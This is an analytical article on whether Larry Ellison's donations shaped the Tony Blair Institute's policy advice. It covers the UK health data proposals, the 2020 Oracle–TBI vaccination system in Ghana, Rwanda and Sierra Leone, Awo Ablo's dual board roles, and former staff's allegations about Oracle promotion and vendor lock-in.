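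In the UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working group* (2025) report on data and technology, the co-chairs recommended expanding the Federated Data Platform, which would benefit Palantir. They wrote that this would take "a willingness to overcome some of the objections from privacy campaigners". If Refsum was there to help Oracle, she did not succeed. The group did support a single patient record much like the one TBI had proposed. Understanding Patient Data reports that the ten-year plan of 3 July 2025 promised to roll out the record to all health and care providers. A different working group gave the detailed advice on a research service, the other idea close to TBI's.

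Patrick Vallance may have been better placed than Refsum to bring TBI's ideas into government. He wrote the foreword to the May 2024 paper as TBI's "strategic counsellor", describing the National Data Trust as "a critical first step". Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, made him science minister about six weeks later.

Blair also lobbied Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, at a private meeting. He told Kyle there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI, stressed the importance of the National Data Library, and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research organisation in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and wrote, "Attaching the initial scoping work from TBI here." TBI had published its paper three months earlier, so the attachment may have been that paper.

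Tony Blair's recommendation of the Ellison Institute to the technology secretary is the most awkward fact here, because it has little to do with TBI's general beliefs about AI and would have helped an organisation linked to TBI's main donor. Nobody has published evidence that Ellison asked for the introduction, and a technology secretary might well want to meet a large investor in research anyway. But an ordinary research company would have had to approach the minister without a former prime minister's recommendation.

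The government replied that it engages with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes details of ministers' meetings every quarter. Neither point addresses whether officials knew of Ellison's gifts when they took TBI's advice.

Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that TBI was not arguing for the NHS to build its own capacity. "They are saying: let's outsource to our buddies," she said. She is right about the May 2024 paper, in which Kakkad and colleagues called the necessary reform of the public sector "an unrealistic undertaking". Her criticism fits the later papers less well. In August 2024 TBI proposed that a unit in the health department build a record that no company would own, and in February 2025 it proposed that Parliament make the National Data Library a public body. Both bodies would still buy technology from outside suppliers.

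Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, agreed that the NHS should use data better, but said that "what's good for Larry Ellison may not be best for the NHS". Even if both want records linked, they would still have to settle who should store them, at what price, and how easily the NHS could switch supplier.

### Where else the ideas came from

The ten-year plan included a Health Data Research Service, "a single, secure gateway to health and care data". The government would fund most of it, and Wellcome, a medical research charity, would host it. Geoghegan and Bulman conclude that the plan contained both of TBI's radical ideas, the front door and the home outside the NHS.

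TBI did not invent the front door. A national gateway already let researchers see what health data existed, and Germany had passed a law providing central access to its data. The Sudlow Review, an independent report on British health data published in November 2024, recommended a national health data service, and TBI welcomed the recommendation as matching its own approach. The review came out six months after TBI's paper, so it cannot prove that the idea predated TBI's proposal, but it suggests that the government could have reached the same policy without TBI.

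Putting the service outside the NHS had less support, as Collins's objection showed, so it is better evidence that TBI had some influence. However, the government partnered with a charity, Wellcome, whereas TBI had wanted industry investors. The choice of Wellcome does not clear TBI in the dispute over Ellison's funding, because Wellcome and Oracle would do different jobs. Wellcome gives the service an institutional home, but a company must still supply the computers. NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* describes a single entry point to several secure research environments, any of which could buy from Oracle.

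TBI was one of several groups behind the National Data Library. It credits the original proposal, for a "British Library for Data", to the centre-right think tank Onward. Labour promised the library in its 2024 manifesto, months before TBI published its plan. TBI's co-author counted at least 18 reports and blogs on the subject in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny*. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) found the same three broad goals in TBI's paper as in earlier government documents, so TBI was partly following ministers.

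### Identity cards as a test

In its National Data Library paper, TBI calls for a single personal number that would connect each citizen's records across government. Blair's own government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006, which provided for identity cards and a national register. The coalition government repealed it in 2010. Ellison's known gifts to TBI began in 2021, so they cannot have given Blair the idea of digital identity.

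In 2002 Blair's government began a huge programme to computerise the NHS, including an electronic record for every patient, and a later government dismantled it. After the attacks of September 2001, Ellison called for a national ID system in the United States and offered to donate the software. The two men seem to have reached much the same view separately, so Ellison more likely funded TBI because he agreed with Blair than to buy Blair's agreement.

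The test concerns only where a belief came from. A donor could still affect how often an institute repeats the belief or which version it prefers. Blair's old support for ID cards also does not explain why he recommended the Ellison Institute to Kyle.

### Contracts so far

Oracle has no known contract from the Health Data Research Service, the National Data Library or the digital ID scheme, but the three projects have spent little on what Oracle sells.

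Work on the library has moved slowly. *National Data Library* (2026), the UK government's January progress update, describes work on what the library should do and how to deliver it, and lists TBI as one of several outside bodies whose reports the government had considered. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies records consultation with over 200 organisations, five trial projects and a £650,000 contract to design the architecture. The contract went to esynergy, a technology consultancy. The larger purchases of storage and computing would come after the design.

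NHS England still says the Health Data Research Service "will be" a single entry point. The government announced its digital ID scheme in September 2025 and originally planned to make it compulsory for proving the right to work, but dropped that requirement in January 2026. It chose its own Government Digital Service to build the scheme, which leaves less room for an outside supplier, though an in-house team can still rent a company's cloud. The single patient record may be the bigger opportunity for Oracle because it would need both record software and data storage.

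## Oracle and the institute's work with governments abroad

In Africa, TBI and Oracle jointly and publicly offered governments an Oracle product, whereas TBI's British papers do not ask ministers to choose Oracle. On 23 November 2020 they announced a cloud system for managing vaccinations, which created an electronic health record for each person when they were vaccinated. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute and Oracle combine to launch cloud-based vaccine management* names Ghana, Rwanda and Sierra Leone as the first users. Ghana, which had kept its vaccination records on paper, began with yellow fever and registered more than 73,000 people in eight days. Rwanda planned to start with the HPV vaccine once secondary schools reopened, and Sierra Leone with routine childhood vaccinations. Covid-19 vaccines would follow when they arrived.

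In its joint press release with TBI, Oracle (2020) promised participating countries the system and technical support free for ten years, until about November 2030. Blair called this part of "a global philanthropic partnership". The countries would own their data, and Oracle said the system could connect to their existing technology. The release does not include a price for the years after 2030 or identify who would pay for clinics' devices and internet connections.

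This was a good offer for a government facing a pandemic with paper records, and Oracle benefited too. In December 2020 Oracle announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, would use its system as the central store for vaccination data. It cited Ghana as proof that "the exact same" system worked, and said it was talking to dozens of countries. Blair described the African project as "a great test case" for digitising entire economies.

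TBI now says it does not advocate for any technology provider, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 launch. At the time, TBI and Oracle were in talks with more than 30 other countries about the same system, and Blair said that vaccination campaigns needed "the highest quality data system" and that Oracle could provide it. TBI could fairly answer that giving software away in an emergency is charity, though that answer will be weaker if Oracle starts charging in 2030.

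Ellison's known gifts came later, so they cannot explain why TBI promoted this system in 2020. At first, TBI may have influenced Ellison instead, with a successful joint project persuading him that the institute was worth funding.

### Retreats, visits and joint calls

TBI already had a health-security partnership with an Ellison institute by September 2021, according to a University of Oxford notice (2021). Geoghegan and colleagues report that by 2023 TBI and Oracle were also holding joint retreats at TBI's London headquarters, which Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, sometimes attended. Senior TBI employees visited Oracle's headquarters in Austin, Texas, and a TBI employee whose job was "scaling and managing" the partnership organised the trips. Former staff also remember earlier, "hush-hush" retreats at Ellison's properties in the United States.

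Retreats are fairly normal between partners who run a health project together. A claim about everyday work is more worrying. One former employee said Oracle staff began putting meetings in TBI employees' calendars to "scope out opportunities", and regular joint calls followed. According to Agência Pública, Oracle wanted to find out what TBI was doing in different countries. That information would be very useful to a company that sells to governments, because TBI's advisers know what a president wants to build long before a ministry publishes a tender. The former employee is anonymous, though, and the reporters do not identify a contract that Oracle won this way.

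### Awo Ablo's two boards

Awo Ablo worked for TBI from its early days and became one of its company directors in 2019. Oracle added her to its own board on 22 March 2022, while she was TBI's executive director for external relations. In the announcement, Oracle (2022) quoted Ellison as saying that her years of work with heads of government would help the company "to better meet the needs of our government customers around the world".

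She held both jobs for three years. TBI promoted her to executive vice president for strategy and partnerships in November 2022, and she left in March 2025 for Co-Impact, where she is president for programmes and strategy. As of 2026, Oracle still lists her as a director. Oracle requires outside directors to own at least 10,000 of its shares within five years of joining, so a senior TBI executive stood to gain personally if Oracle did well.

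Oracle classifies Ablo as an independent director in its proxy statements, the documents it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. The New York Stock Exchange's detailed tests of independence mostly concern a director's ties to the company itself, including payments between the company and the director's employer. Ellison's gifts came from his foundation, so they probably fell outside those tests.

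But the board must also consider other relevant relationships. In its 2022 proxy statement, Oracle (2022) told shareholders that it had considered Michael Boskin, a director employed by Stanford University, because Stanford had received donations from Oracle and members of its board. It did not list Ellison's donations to Ablo's employer, TBI, although they probably came to more than a third of TBI's turnover that year. Shareholders could see from Ablo's biography that she worked at TBI, but not who funded it. In the next available statement, Oracle (2025) again listed only the Stanford relationship, although Ablo had spent about nine months of that financial year at TBI.

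The omission matters to shareholders partly because by September 2025 Ablo sat on the board's governance committee, which monitors Ellison's use of his Oracle shares as security for personal loans. He had pledged 346 million shares.

The classification concerns whether Ablo could supervise Oracle's management, so it is irrelevant to the governments that TBI advises. A health minister in Accra would want to know whether TBI's advice was independent of Oracle, and one of TBI's directors was also legally bound to act in Oracle's interests.

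### What former staff say about Kenya, Ethiopia and Africa more widely

TBI had an important base in Nairobi, Kenya, where former staff complain that a broad range of work shrank to pushing Oracle's technology. One recalled that Kenyan officials heard the Oracle pitch so often that they referred sarcastically to "Uncle Larry". Agência Pública attributes this story to a former senior employee, who also said TBI was becoming "a branch of Larry Ellison" and that people saw it as "colonising" the local technology scene. The Kenyan account is the most direct allegation that TBI sold Oracle's products, but the "Uncle Larry" story rests on one anonymous man's memory. Neither article includes confirmation from a Kenyan official or says what Kenya bought.

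In 2020, with Ethiopia on the brink of civil war, TBI was working on a draft AI policy that called for self-driving cars. The draft, which the reporters saw, praised the country's "ideal terrain variations" and opportunities to test vehicles on real roads. Someone who appears to be one of its authors had commented, "So we're saying test in Ethiopia because of its challenging terrain…?"

The draft is good evidence that TBI could be badly out of touch with a country it was advising, but it says little about Ellison's influence, because self-driving cars are not an Oracle product and the draft dates from the year before his known gifts began. If anything, it suggests that TBI was already over-enthusiastic about technology without his money. It was also only a draft, and the comment shows that at least one person on the project had noticed the problem.

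Marvin Akuagwuagwu, the former data analyst who spoke on the record, worked on Covid vaccine delivery in TBI's Africa advisory unit in 2022 and 2023. He said he warned senior colleagues about unreliable electricity and cybersecurity when TBI was introducing new technology. A clinic without power cannot open patient records stored in the cloud, and a national database of health records is an attractive target for hackers. He said his colleagues dismissed his concerns. "You have to downplay those negative things," he told the reporters. He also described persuading countries with widespread hunger and unemployment to commit to "fancy projects like using drones and AI".

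His account is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones, because TBI could answer him specifically and he was describing his own experience. But the remarks the reporters print are about technology in general, and he does not accuse TBI of favouring Oracle.

Two anonymous employees recall that sections about risks started disappearing from their draft reports. Agência Pública adds that "higher-ups" removed them. Editors cut reports for many reasons, and long lists of risks are easy to cut, but both employees noticed the same pattern, and it fits what Akuagwuagwu says about playing down problems. Nobody has published the earlier and later drafts, which would show whether the cuts were mostly to warnings about technology.

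The two versions of the investigation also differ on how far staff went against their own judgement. Geoghegan and colleagues write that some staff "did not believe" Oracle's technology was always in a country's best interests. Agência Pública writes that some described having to push it while knowing it was not. The second charge is much more serious, and neither article gives a named example of it.

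### How a free system can become expensive

Some staff worried about vendor lock-in. One said that advising governments to use Oracle's cloud risked "trapping" them in systems that are "initially free but will start charging in future". A hypothetical health ministry shows how that could happen:

1. The ministry accepts a free records system. Clinics enter millions of records, nurses learn the software, and developers connect other systems to it, such as the one for ordering vaccines.
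2. The free period ends. A rival offers an equally good system for $3m a year.
3. Switching would cost $10m, because the ministry would have to convert the records, rebuild the connections, retrain staff and run both systems for a while.
4. Over five years, switching would therefore cost $25m, made up of $10m for the move and $15m for the rival's fees. The original supplier can charge almost $5m a year, two-thirds more than its rival, and the ministry still has no financial reason to leave.

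The extra amount that the supplier can charge each year is roughly the cost of switching divided by the number of years the ministry plans ahead. The supplier can charge this without hiding anything or breaking a promise. The African countries own their data under the vaccination offer, which makes the third step cheaper, but they would still have to retrain people and rebuild connections if they switched. A price cap agreed at the start and a tested way of exporting the records would each help more. TBI now recommends similar protections in its paper on AI sovereignty.

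In 2021 Rwanda issued a public tender for a new database management system. Geoghegan and colleagues quote the tender, in which the government complained of "a very high cost for support and licensing for Oracle systems" and said it wanted to move to something affordable. Less than fourteen months earlier, President Paul Kagame had praised the vaccination partnership in Oracle's press release. The two positions are compatible, since the vaccination system was free and the bills must have been for other Oracle products.

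The tender is evidence that dependence on Oracle can be expensive for an African government, but not that TBI caused the dependence. TBI and the charity that preceded it had worked in Rwanda for many years, but the reporters do not show that they recommended the systems Rwanda was trying to leave. Governments all over the world bought Oracle databases without Blair's advice. The tender also shows that lock-in raises the cost of leaving without making it impossible, since a completely trapped customer would not bother to look for another supplier.

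It is too early to know how the vaccination system will turn out. The free period has about four years left, and Oracle could then extend it or charge a modest or large fee.

TBI denies any part in procurement and says it is "impartial when supporting government clients in technology delivery". Both statements could be true of the vaccination system without addressing the staff's worry. A government that accepts free software may never hold a competition between suppliers, so there would be no procurement for TBI to take part in. Oracle already has the records by the time the government has to pay.

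### Why TBI's technology work grew

TBI provided technology-related support in one in five of the countries where it worked in 2020, and in more than four in five in 2022. The investigation presents this increase as part of the change that followed Ellison's funding, but other causes could explain at least some of it.

During the pandemic, governments suddenly needed software to track infections, book vaccinations and issue travel certificates. The vaccination system probably accounts for some of the increase, because each country that adopted it would presumably count as receiving technology-related support. The figure covers any technology from any supplier, so it cannot show how much of the work involved Oracle.

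TBI's technology work doesn't seem to have declined after the pandemic, so the pandemic was probably not the only reason for it. At the end of 2024, TBI still called over 90 per cent of its projects technology-driven. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures count countries rather than projects, but it suggests a lasting change in what TBI does.

TBI says the work grew because its clients asked for it. Many probably did, especially after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and governments wanted AI strategies. But demand for subsidised advice is weak evidence of what a government most needs. Ellison's grant for governance work in Africa presumably let TBI offer help that some governments would not have bought at full price. A finance minister who would have preferred an expert on tax collection may well accept a free expert on digital government. Client demand and Ellison's money could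 therefore both have driven the growth.

In its published replies to the investigation, TBI has not given a breakdown of its projects by supplier or a list of cases in which it advised a government against an Oracle product. Either would help to distinguish its support for technology in general from support for Oracle.

### What client governments say

Governments that work with TBI have mostly praised it in public. Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, called the vaccination partnership evidence of his country's "drive to digitalize" its health system. David Moinina Sengeh, then Sierra Leone's education minister and chief innovation officer, said it would be a key step in digitising services for everyone. Both statements come from publicity for the 2020 launch, so they express the governments' hopes for the system and are not evidence of how it performed.

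Ethiopia is the most interesting case because of the draft policy. In July 2026 Blair visited the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a state body. Its director general, Worku Gachena, thanked TBI for "supporting Ethiopia's digitalization journey", and the two institutes agreed to expand their work together, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), a report from the Ethiopian News Agency. The report does not mention self-driving cars or Oracle. Worku was not responding to the allegations, and state media are unlikely to publish criticism of a visiting partner. But Ethiopia has worked with TBI for at least six years and wants to do more, which is some evidence that its officials find the advice useful.
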